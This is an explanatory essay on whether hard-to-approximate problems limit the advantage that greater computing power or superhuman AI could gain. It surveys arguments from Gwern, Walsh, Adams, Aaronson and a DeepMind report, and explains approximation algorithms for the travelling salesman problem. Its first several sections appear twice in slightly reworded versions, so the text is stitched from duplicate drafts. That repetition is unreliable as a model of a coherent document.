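# Does more computing power bring real-world superiority when many problems are hard to approximate?

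## The argument that hard problems limit what computing power can buy

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Its best-known results concern tasks for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most specialists believe none exists. Many of these tasks are practical, such as routing vans, scheduling staff or laying out circuits. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that a machine with vastly more computing power than people have would face the same limits and gain little. Others reply that the theorems have almost no bearing on real tasks.

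A delivery van that has to visit 20 addresses and return to its starting point can choose from about 60 quadrillion round trips. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need almost two years to find the shortest. In the same time, a computer a million times faster could handle only 24 addresses. Sceptics find this kind of arithmetic persuasive, but no serious routing program checks every trip. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, researchers had by 2007 found a tour through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Much of the dispute is about which of these results is the better guide to other problems.

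### Problems, instances and growth

Complexity theorists distinguish a problem from its instances. A problem is a general task, such as finding the shortest round trip through any given list of cities. An instance is one particular input, such as a driver's list for today. Complexity theory describes how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the instance, usually written *n*. It mainly distinguishes polynomial growth, where the number of steps is at most some fixed power of *n*, from exponential growth, where each unit added to *n* multiplies the work. The table shows the difference for a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

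| Size of instance (*n*) | *n*² steps | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 125 microseconds | 13 days |
| 70 | 4.9 microseconds | 343 microseconds | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Compute is the amount of calculation available to a system, measured as processors multiplied by running time. How much more compute helps depends on how quickly the number of steps a method takes grows with the size of the instance. With a million times more compute, a method that takes *n*³ steps can handle instances 100 times larger. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle instances only about 20 units larger, because each added unit doubles the number of steps, and 20 doublings multiply it by about a million.

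The class P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Strictly, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a round trip shorter than 500 kilometres exists. Anyone who has such a trip can prove that the answer is yes by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast general method for it would give a fast general method for all of them. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are also in NP.

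No fast general method for an NP-hard problem exists unless P = NP, and nobody has proved that P and NP differ. In *P =? NP*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2017) calls this one of the great open problems of science and explains why he thinks it is reasonable to conjecture that they differ.

Such statements usually describe the worst case, the hardest instance of a given size. The average case, a typical instance drawn from some stated distribution, can be quite different. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of sorting a list. Merge sort never needs more than about *n* log *n* steps to sort *n* items, while Quicksort can need *n*² on an unlucky or maliciously chosen input. Programmers often choose Quicksort anyway because it finishes sooner on most lists. For NP-hard problems, they typically rely on heuristics, methods that often give good answers but don't guarantee them.

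### When even a near-optimal answer is hard

Some NP-hard problems become easy when a near-optimal answer is enough. In the knapsack problem, a packer has items of various weights and values and wants the most valuable load that stays within a bag's weight limit. Finding the best load is NP-hard, but the packer can round the values to a coarser scale and solve the rounded version exactly in polynomial time. Finer rounding takes more steps but can guarantee an error of at most 1%, or 0.1%, on every instance.

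Theorists measure such guarantees by the approximation ratio, which is how many times worse than the optimum a method's answer can be in the worst case. A routing method with a ratio of 1.5 never returns a trip more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. A problem is hard to approximate when, under a stated assumption, no fast general method can guarantee even a near-optimal answer.

MAX-3SAT is the standard example. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three different true-or-false variables, some perhaps negated, with "or", as in "*x* or not-*y* or *z*". The task is to set the variables so that as many clauses as possible are true. Suppose there are 1,000 clauses and someone sets every variable by tossing a coin, without looking at the formula. A clause is false only if all three of its parts are false, which happens with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, so on average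 7/8 of the clauses, or 875, are true. Setting the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of true clauses, guarantees at least 875.

In 1997 the Swedish computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee any constant fraction above the coin toss's average of 7/8 of the clauses, even for formulas in which some setting satisfies every clause. A fast method guaranteed to satisfy 876 of every 1,000 clauses in all such formulas, however large, would prove that P = NP. In the terms above, the coin toss has an average ratio of 8/7, and no fast method can guarantee a better constant ratio unless P = NP.

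This result rests on the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem of 1992, which shows that any proof of an NP statement can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols will probably catch an error. Theorists can use the theorem to convert any formula into one that is either fully satisfiable or far from it, so a good enough approximation would settle whether the original formula is satisfiable.

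All these results are conditional. Håstad's assumes only that P ≠ NP. Others need stronger conjectures, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT (deciding whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause) takes time exponential in the number of variables. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists candidate refutations of this hypothesis produced by AI systems among recent achievements of AI.

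### The sceptical argument

Gwern, who rejects the argument, has also given it its most explicit form. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. Any agent can solve such problems only on small instances.
3. The best agent will therefore solve instances only slightly larger than its rivals can.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly larger reward.
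5. Slightly larger rewards have small consequences, even in the long run.
6. If each AI has small consequences, so do all of them together.

It follows that better AI changes little. *Complexity no Bar to AI* grants that the reasoning is valid and attacks the premises.

As it stands, the second premise concerns exact solutions, so it doesn't rule out settling for a good approximate answer. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016) argues that approximation has limits too. Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. Computational complexity is the last of his six reasons. He points out that even exponentially improving machines are too slow for methods whose computing requirements grow faster than exponentially. He concedes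 that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI researchers use heuristics to cope. But he holds that the quality of heuristics also has fundamental limits, and that some classes of problems will defeat even a superhuman intelligence, "even approximately". If P ≠ NP, he is right about the worst case, as MAX-3SAT shows. However, he does not name such a class or a useful task that falls into one.

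Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, drew a more modest conclusion. In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he reasons that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, that intelligence is likewise a collection of tasks of very different complexity, and that people who work at the boundary of the hard ones will always have work. This is a claim about jobs more than about power. His own example of what machines do well, chess and Go, also weakens it. Generalised to boards of any size, both games are NP-hard, yet machines beat every human at them. More recently Myhrvold has given another reason for doubt, one that complexity theory has no bearing on. As Intellectual Ventures' *IV CEO Nathan Myhrvold Shares AI Insights* (2025) reports, he thinks human-level intelligence still needs "three to five miracles", because present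 systems cannot form new abstract concepts and reason about them.

Keith Adams, who worked at FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory, from its early days, gives the fullest recent statement of this argument. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is.*, complains that debates about superintelligence depend on a word nobody can define, so anyone who states a limit can be told that a still smarter machine would get past it. "Hardness", however, has a definition that covers every possible program. Adams lists three NP-complete problems (the shortest round trip, the satisfiability of a logical formula, and the knapsack) and argues that any AI faces natural obstacles of this kind, as we do. He would also like engineers to build such obstacles on purpose, as cryptographers do. He concludes that those who want to nationalise the AI industry or ban branches of research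 should first produce a formal case as rigorous as complexity theory.

His three examples do not support the picture of a box, though. All are NP-complete, and in that sense equally hard. Yet an efficient algorithm can get as close as we like to the best knapsack packing, while for the optimisation version of satisfiability, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better result than assigning values by coin toss, assuming P ≠ NP. Knowing that a problem is NP-complete is therefore not enough to determine how much an AI would lose by accepting an imperfect answer.

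Others have applied the same reasoning to particular fields. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* cites the undecidability of first-order logic and the NP-completeness of satisfiability as reasons for doubt about AI in mathematics. The writer Ramez Naam has built a model of machine self-improvement on the assumption that the difficulty of designing intelligence rises steeply.

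### Replies to the premises

The first premise attracts the most objections, because it moves from theorems about problems to a claim about tasks. A real-world task is nearly always a single instance of a problem, or a narrow family of instances. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that if a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no deterministic method can solve every instance in polynomial time, but somebody with one instance to solve may still find a regularity in it, use a heuristic, or arrange things so that the problem never comes up. Gwern lists many more ways around hardness. A method can use randomness and accept a tiny chance of error. It can also specialise, as the sorting method Timsort does by exploiting the partial order in most real lists. The user can also change the problem, as when a warehouse owner paints lines on the floor for robots that navigate poorly. Gwern's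 list of tasks that are hard in theory even includes training neural networks, which engineers do every day.

This reply is strong, but it assumes that nobody deliberately chooses hard instances, as cipher designers do. In the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI*, a defender of the post accepts that some ciphers may withstand even a superintelligence, and doubts only that this would matter to a machine with other ways to get what it wants. Hard instances can also arise without an adversary. Aaronson remarks in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that people who explicitly ask for optimal solutions often run into hard instances by doing so. An ordinary timetabling problem may have plenty of decent solutions that are easy to find, while the best one is hard to find.

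Premises 2 and 3 depend on how much further the best agent gets than the rest. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes two points about this. The first is that complexity theory ignores constant factors, so better code or specialised chips can make one agent several orders of magnitude faster than another that faces the same growth curve. The second is that a powerful agent can acquire more hardware, which Gwern suggests might double the feasible size of an instance, or multiply it by ten or more. That might be true for polynomial methods, but the sceptics have the stronger case on brute force. For a 2ⁿ method, going from *n* = 50 to *n* = 100 takes about a million billion times more compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines cheaper hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years at that pace would multiply it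 by ten billion, and if all of this counted as raw speed, exhaustive search could handle an *n* only 33 larger.

The argument from hard problems fails if better heuristics are available. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also quotes Aaronson's observation that P ≠ NP would limit brains as much as computers, and so implies nothing about the difference between them. To defeat humanity, machines would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" over a billion years of evolution, not a fast way to solve arbitrary NP problems.

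Let OPT be the value of the best possible answer to some instance, H the value people achieve and A the value an AI achieves. A hardness theorem concerns how close A is guaranteed to come to OPT on the worst instance, and it doesn't determine H. The AI's advantage is A − H, which can be at most OPT − H, the amount by which people fall short of the optimum. If people already get 99.9% of the way to the optimum, no machine can do much better, however easy the problem. If they get 60% of the way, a machine that gets 90% of the way is far ahead even if it can never reach the optimum.

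It is less clear what produces a larger A. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in 2015 that if P ≠ NP, some problems can only ever be solved approximately, and that better solutions will then come from extra hardware, not higher intelligence. Genewein and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view. They call more compute "famously ineffective" against NP-hard problems and credit progress, in chess for instance, to better ways of directing the search. For an AI with a great many processors, Yampolskiy's view implies that compute is the only thing that helps, while the DeepMind researchers' view implies that it helps to the extent that a person or machine uses it to develop a better method.

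*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), a later reply to Walsh, takes a softer position. Yampolskiy writes that a superintelligence need not solve undecidable problems to deserve the name, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also suggests that quantum computers or other new machines would avoid most complexity limits. This is the weakest part of his case, because no known quantum algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

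The fourth premise, which is not about complexity, links performance on a task to reward. Gwern objects that in a competition, a small improvement in performance can bring a large reward. A horse can win the prize by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company whose profit is a few percent of revenue would gain a great deal by removing the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes. Gwern also points to animal brains, where each added neuron seems to bring less than the one before. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but is not eleven times better at catching mice. Yet humans, with about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have remade the planet. Without the competitive examples, I would not rely heavily on this comparison, because elephants have roughly three times as many neurons as humans and have not had a similar effect.

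## The argument that hard problems limit what computing power can buy

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Its best-known results concern tasks for which nobody has found a fast general method and most specialists believe none exists. Many of these tasks are practical, such as routing vans, scheduling staff or laying out circuits. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what these results imply for a machine with vastly more computing power than people have. Some conclude that it would face the same limits as everyone else and gain little. Others reply that the theorems have almost no bearing on real tasks.

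A delivery van looking for the shortest round trip through 20 addresses has about 60 quadrillion possible routes. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need almost two years. In the same time, a computer a million times faster could manage 24 addresses, only four more. Sceptics are impressed by this kind of arithmetic, but no serious routing program checks every trip. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, researchers had by 2007 found a tour through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Much of the dispute is over which of these two facts about the same problem is the better guide to other problems.

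### Problems, instances and growth

Complexity theorists distinguish a problem from its instances. A problem is a general task, such as finding the shortest round trip through any given list of cities. An instance is one particular input, such as a driver's list of cities for today. The theory describes how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with *n*, the size of the instance. The main distinction is between polynomial growth, where the number of steps is at most some fixed power of *n*, and exponential growth, where each unit added to *n* multiplies the number of steps. The table shows the difference for a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

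| Size of instance (*n*) | *n*² steps | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 125 microseconds | 13 days |
| 70 | 4.9 microseconds | 343 microseconds | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Compute is the amount of calculation available to a system, measured as processors multiplied by running time. How much more a system can do with extra compute depends on how fast the number of steps grows with *n*, the size of the problem instance. With a million times more compute, a method that takes *n*³ steps can handle instances 100 times larger, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps can only increase *n* by about 20, because each increase of one doubles the steps and 20 doublings multiply them by about a million.

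The class P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Strictly, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a round trip shorter than 500 kilometres exists. Anyone who has such a trip can prove that the answer is yes by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast general method for it would give one for each of them. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are also in NP.

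No fast general method exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, and nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. In *P =? NP*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2017) counts the question among the great open problems of science and explains why he thinks it reasonable to conjecture that P ≠ NP.

Such statements usually describe the worst case, the hardest instance of a given size. The average case, a typical instance drawn from some stated distribution, can be quite different. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of sorting a list. Merge sort never takes more than about *n* log *n* steps, while Quicksort can take *n*² on an unlucky or malicious input. Programmers often choose Quicksort anyway because it finishes sooner on most lists. For NP-hard problems, they typically use heuristics, methods that often give good answers but carry no guarantee.

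### When even a near-optimal answer is hard

Some NP-hard problems become easy if a slightly imperfect answer is acceptable. In the knapsack problem, a packer has items of various weights and values and wants the most valuable load that a bag's weight limit allows. Finding the best load is NP-hard, but the packer can round all the values to a coarser scale and solve the rounded version exactly in polynomial time. Finer rounding takes more steps but brings the answer closer to the optimum, so the packer can guarantee an error of at most 1%, or 0.1%, on every instance.

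Theorists measure such guarantees by the approximation ratio, which is how many times worse than the optimum a method's answer can be in the worst case. A routing method with a ratio of 1.5 never returns a trip more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. A problem is hard to approximate when, under a stated assumption, no fast general method can guarantee a near-optimal answer.

MAX-3SAT is the standard example. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three different true-or-false variables by "or", with a "not" in front of some of them, such as "*x* or not-*y* or *z*". The task is to set the variables so that as many clauses as possible are true. Suppose there are 1,000 clauses and each variable is set by a coin toss. A clause fails only if all three of its parts are false, which happens with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. Coin tossing therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses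 on average, or 875 out of 1,000, without looking at the formula. Setting the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of satisfied clauses, guarantees at least 875.

The refined coin toss has an approximation ratio of 8/7, and no fast method can guarantee a better one unless P = NP. In 1997 the Swedish computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any constant fraction of clauses above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas in which some setting satisfies every clause. A fast method that guaranteed 876 clauses in every 1,000 on all such formulas, however large, would therefore establish that P = NP.

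This result rests on the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem of 1992, by which anyone can rewrite a proof of an NP statement so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols will probably catch an error. Theorists can use the theorem to convert any formula into one that is either fully satisfiable or a fixed fraction short of it. Because of this gap, a good enough approximation would settle whether the original formula is satisfiable.

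All these results are conditional. Håstad's assumes only that P ≠ NP, but others need stronger conjectures. One of these is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists candidate refutations of this hypothesis by AI systems among recent AI achievements.

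### The sceptical argument

Gwern, who rejects the argument, has also given it its most explicit form. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. Any agent can solve such problems only on small instances.
3. The best agent will therefore solve instances only slightly larger than its rivals can.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly larger reward.
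5. Slightly larger rewards have small consequences, even in the long run.
6. If each AI has small consequences, so do all of them together.

It follows that better AI changes little. Gwern grants that the reasoning is valid and attacks the premises.

The second premise covers only exact solutions, so one could object that a good approximate answer is enough. Toby Walsh tries to answer this objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. Computational complexity is the last of his six reasons. He points out that even exponentially improving machines are too slow for methods whose computing requirements grow faster than exponentially. He concedes that much of complexity theory concerns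 the worst case and that AI researchers manage by using heuristics. But he argues that the quality of heuristics also has fundamental limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems, "even approximately". If P ≠ NP, he is right about the worst case, and MAX-3SAT is an example. However, he does not name such a class or a useful task that falls into one.

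Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, drew a more modest conclusion. In a passage reproduced in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he reasons that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, that intelligence is likewise a collection of tasks of very different complexity, and that people who push at the boundary of the hard ones will never lack work. This claim is more about jobs than about power. His own example of what machines do well, chess and Go, also counts against it, because both games are at least NP-hard on boards of arbitrary size and machines beat every human at them. Myhrvold has another reason for doubt. According to Intellectual Ventures' *IV CEO Nathan Myhrvold Shares AI Insights* (2025), he thinks human-level intelligence still needs "three to five miracles", since present systems cannot create new abstract concepts and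 reason about them. Complexity theory has no bearing on whether he is right about that.

The fullest recent statement of this argument comes from Keith Adams, who was at FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory, when it started in 2013. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is.*, Adams (2026) complains that nobody can define "intelligence", so people in debates about superintelligence can answer any proposed limit by saying that a smarter machine would get past it. "Hardness" has a definition, and it covers every possible program. Adams lists three NP-complete problems (the shortest round trip, the satisfiability of a logical formula, and the knapsack) and argues that natural obstacles like these surround any AI, just as they surround people. He would also like engineers to build such obstacles deliberately, as cryptographers do. He concludes that those who want to nationalise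 the AI industry or ban branches of research should first produce a formal case as rigorous as complexity theory.

His three examples do not support the picture of a box, though. All are NP-complete, and in that sense equally hard. But we can get as close as we like to the best solution of the knapsack problem, while for the optimisation version of satisfiability it is hard to guarantee a better result than random guessing would give. So we can't tell from a problem's NP-completeness how much an AI would lose by accepting an imperfect answer.

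Others have applied the same reasoning to particular fields. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* cites the undecidability of first-order logic and the NP-completeness of satisfiability as grounds for doubt about AI in mathematics. The writer Ramez Naam has built a model of machine self-improvement that assumes the difficulty of designing intelligence rises steeply.

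### Replies to the premises

The first premise attracts the most objections, because it moves from theorems about problems to a claim about tasks. A real-world task is nearly always a single instance of a problem, or a narrow family of instances. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that if a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no deterministic method can solve every instance in polynomial time. Somebody with one instance to solve may still find a regularity in it, use a heuristic, or arrange matters so that the problem never comes up. Gwern lists many other ways around the difficulty. A method can use randomness and accept a tiny chance of error. It can specialise, like the sorting method Timsort, which exploits the fact that most real lists are already partly sorted. The user can also change the problem, as when a warehouse owner whose robots navigate poorly paints lines on the floor.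 Gwern's examples of tasks that are hard in theory include training neural networks, which engineers do every day.

This reply is strong, but it assumes that nobody deliberately chooses hard instances, as cipher designers do. In the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI*, a defender of the post accepts that some ciphers may withstand even a superintelligence, and doubts only that this would matter to a machine with other means of achieving its goals. Hard instances can also arise without an adversary. Aaronson remarks in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that people often run into them because they explicitly ask for optimal solutions. A school timetabling problem may have plenty of decent solutions that are easy to find and a best one that is hard to find.

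Premises 2 and 3 depend on how much further the best agent gets than the rest. Gwern notes that complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two agents who face the same growth curve can still differ in speed by several orders of magnitude because one has better code or specialised chips. A powerful agent can also acquire more hardware. The essay suggests that this might double the size of instance an agent can solve, or multiply it by ten or more. That might be true for polynomial methods, but the sceptics have the stronger argument on brute force. For a 2ⁿ method, going from *n* = 50 to *n* = 100 takes about a million billion times more compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines cheaper hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years at that pace would multiply it by ten billion, and if all of this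 growth counted as raw speed, exhaustive search could handle an *n* about 33 larger.

The argument fails if better heuristics are available. In another passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Aaronson observes that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as much as computers, and so implies nothing about the difference between them. To defeat humanity, he argues, machines would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" over a billion years of evolution, not a fast way to solve arbitrary NP problems.

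Let OPT be the value of the best possible answer to some instance of a problem, H the value people achieve and A the value an AI achieves. A hardness theorem limits how close A can be guaranteed to come to OPT on the worst instance, but it does not determine H. The AI's advantage is A − H, which can be at most OPT − H. If people already get 99.9% of the way to the optimum, no machine can gain much over them, even on an easy problem. If they get 60% of the way, a machine that reaches 90% is far ahead, even if it can never reach the optimum.

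It is less clear what would produce a larger A. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a point-by-point reply to Walsh, Roman Yampolskiy (2017) recalls his earlier view that if P ≠ NP, certain problems will always allow only approximate solutions, and that improvements will then come only from extra hardware, not from higher intelligence. Genewein and colleagues hold nearly the reverse. They call more compute "famously ineffective" against NP-hard problems and credit progress, in chess for instance, to better ways of directing the search. If they are right, having a great many processors helps an AI to the extent that a person or machine uses them to find a better method.

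Yampolskiy has since softened his position. He writes that a machine need not solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also suggests that quantum computers or other new machines would avoid most complexity limits. This is the weakest part of his case, because no known quantum algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

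The fourth premise, which links performance on a task to reward, does not concern complexity. Gwern objects that in a competition, a small gain in performance can bring a very large reward. A horse that wins by a fraction of a second takes the prize. A shipping company whose profit is a few percent of revenue would gain a great deal by removing the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes. Gwern also points to animal brains, where each added neuron seems to bring less than the one before. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but is not eleven times better at catching mice, yet humans, with about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have remade the planet. The comparison proves little by itself, since elephants have roughly three times as many neurons as humans and have had no comparable effect. The commercial examples are better, but they too depend on the setting. A hospital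 that plans its shifts 1% more efficiently saves about 1% and does not put a rival hospital out of business.

Small gains do not always add up to a large one. In Walsh's example, each improvement is half the size of the one before, so a system never gets beyond doubling its original ability. Yampolskiy counters with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose terms also shrink but whose sum grows without limit, though it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. Both are correct, but neither example establishes which pattern real-world gains follow. Gwern's argument against the fifth premise is more concrete. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)), or about 0.94 per game. Gwern calculates that its chance of winning a five-game match is about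 99.8%. This figure is rough because it treats the expected score as a probability of victory, although a draw counts as half a point. Still, repetition turns a good advantage in each game into near-certain victory overall, provided the rival cannot copy whatever produces the advantage.

The last premise does not account for how easily software can be copied. Training a human Go champion takes 15 years or more, while the owner of a Go program can install it on another computer. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of AI systems, each no cleverer than a person but much faster, and find it hard to deny that together they would amount to a superintelligence. These systems would not overcome exponential growth, since a million copies can divide a search at most a million ways, which again adds 20 to *n*. But most of what large organisations do is not one enormous search. The DeepMind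 researchers leave open which tasks a group of AI systems would do better than its individual members.

Genewein and colleagues write that complexity theory limits any superintelligence, but that its negative results may be "somewhat vacuous in practice". No machine will play provably perfect chess, for example, but a superintelligence will still beat its opponents. To rule out something that matters, one would need theorems about problems that are hard and also lack good approximate solutions, and they consider present theory much more limited there. This understates three decades of work, because the PCP theorem and Håstad's result are theorems of exactly that kind. But these theorems describe only the worst case. To matter in practice, a theorem would have to show that good approximations are out of reach on the instances engineers actually meet. Such results are rare outside cryptography,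 where they rest on further assumptions. Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems the only way to learn how good the approximations get, and how much computation they need, is to find them and run them.

The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* describes the present as an "Optiland", in which AI and other advances in computing bring most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while the codes it would break remain unbroken.

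### From a better answer to an advantage

Better AI could change a good deal without justifying the fears that Adams attacks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Here, a decisive advantage means a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined. A firm can earn billions from better routes without coming close to that. So answering the sceptics on premises 1 to 3 does not by itself establish the more dramatic claims about what superior computing power would bring.

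Whether it brings anything in a given field depends on three questions:

1. **How far are the best methods from the optimum?** Where theorists can prove a bound on the best possible answer, the distance between that bound and the best answer found is the optimality gap. It limits the headroom, the room for improvement between current performance and the best possible. Where no such bound exists, headroom is a matter of estimate.
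2. **Does more computing power narrow the gap?** It may do so directly, through longer search, or indirectly, by helping people or machines to discover better heuristics. Or the obstacle may be something that calculation does not supply, such as information about the world.
3. **Does a narrower gap win anything?** A slightly better answer can be worth a slightly larger profit, a whole market or a war, and it can also be worth nothing, if the old answer was already good enough.

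## Delivery routes: a hard problem with almost nothing left to gain

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip that visits every place on a list once. It is NP-hard, and how closely a fast method can approximate the best tour depends on the distances allowed. If the distances can be any numbers, no fast method can guarantee a tour within any fixed ratio of the optimum unless P = NP. Suppose only some pairs of places have a road between them, and we give every road a length of 1 and every missing road an enormous length. A method that never returned a tour more than 100 times as long as the shortest one would have to avoid the missing roads whenever possible. We could therefore use it to decide whether a tour without missing roads exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

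Real distances are less arbitrary. In the metric version of the problem, a trip is the same length in both directions, and going directly from one place to another is never longer than going through a third. Road distances meet the second condition if each entry in the table gives the shortest route between two addresses.

### What theorists can guarantee

The standard method for the metric version dates from the 1970s, when Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov discovered it independently. It has three steps:

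1. Connect all the places with the cheapest possible network of links. The best tour minus one link also connects everything, so this network costs no more than the best tour.
2. Find the places where an odd number of links meet, and join them in pairs as cheaply as possible. A tour of just these places costs no more than the full tour. Taking every other link of it gives two ways of pairing them, and the cheaper one costs at most half as much as the best tour.
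3. An even number of links now meet at every place, so a driver can travel along each link once and end at the start. Skipping places already visited turns this trip into a tour and never makes it longer.

The result is at most 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 times as long as the best tour. *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan, 2020) was the first paper to improve on this ratio for all metric instances. Its method replaces the shortest network with one drawn at random from a carefully chosen distribution, which provably lowers the ratio by at least 10⁻³⁶. An unreviewed preprint, *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (2026), claims a reduction of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰. On a tour of 7.5 million kilometres, that would lower the guaranteed maximum length by far less than the width of a proton. The method may be much better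 than the proof guarantees, since Karlin and her colleagues knew of no instance on which its average result is worse than 4/3 of the optimum.

*New Inapproximability Bounds for TSP* (Karpinski, Lampis and Schmied, 2013) proved that no fast method can guarantee a tour shorter than 123/122 times the optimum unless P = NP. Papers still cite that figure, but *Weighted amplifiers and inapproximability results for Travelling Salesman problem* (Chlebík and Chlebíková, 2020) raised it to 117/116, about 0.86% above the optimum. Nobody knows where the true limit lies between 0.86% and 50%. When distances are straight lines on a flat map, fast methods can guarantee a tour as close to the optimum as the user likes, although greater accuracy takes more time, as *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP* (Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng, 2026) notes.

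### Finding a tour and proving how good it is

Most programs that find very good tours offer no guarantees. They start with a complete tour and improve it by local search. The simplest improvement removes two links and reconnects the two pieces the other way, which can remove a crossing. The Lin-Kernighan method makes longer chains of such changes. It removes a link, adds a shorter one from a loose end to a nearby place, removes one of that place's existing links, and continues as long as the removed links are longer in total than the added ones. If joining the loose ends then gives a shorter tour, the program keeps it and starts again.

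LKH, a program by the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun, is the leading version of this method. It exchanges up to five links at a time and considers only a few promising neighbours for each place. Helsgaun also runs it many times, then searches for the best tour built mainly from links those runs found.

Local search can't tell how much shorter the best tour might be. For that, researchers calculate a lower bound, a length that no tour can beat. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains how Concorde, the standard program for this, does it:

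1. It gives every possible link a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the link and 0 that it doesn't. Fractions are allowed, so half a salesman may take each of two roads.
2. It requires the values of the links at each stop to add up to two, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. For any group of stops, the links that connect the group to the rest must also add up to at least two, which prevents separate loops.
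3. It finds the values that give the smallest total length. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even at great size. Every real tour obeys the rules, so none can be shorter than this total.
4. It looks for further rules that all tours obey but the present fractional answer breaks. Each such rule, called a cutting plane, can raise the bound.
5. When new rules stop helping, it picks a link and splits the problem in two, one part in which the tour must use the link and one in which it must not. It discards any part whose bound shows that it can't contain a shorter tour than the best one known.

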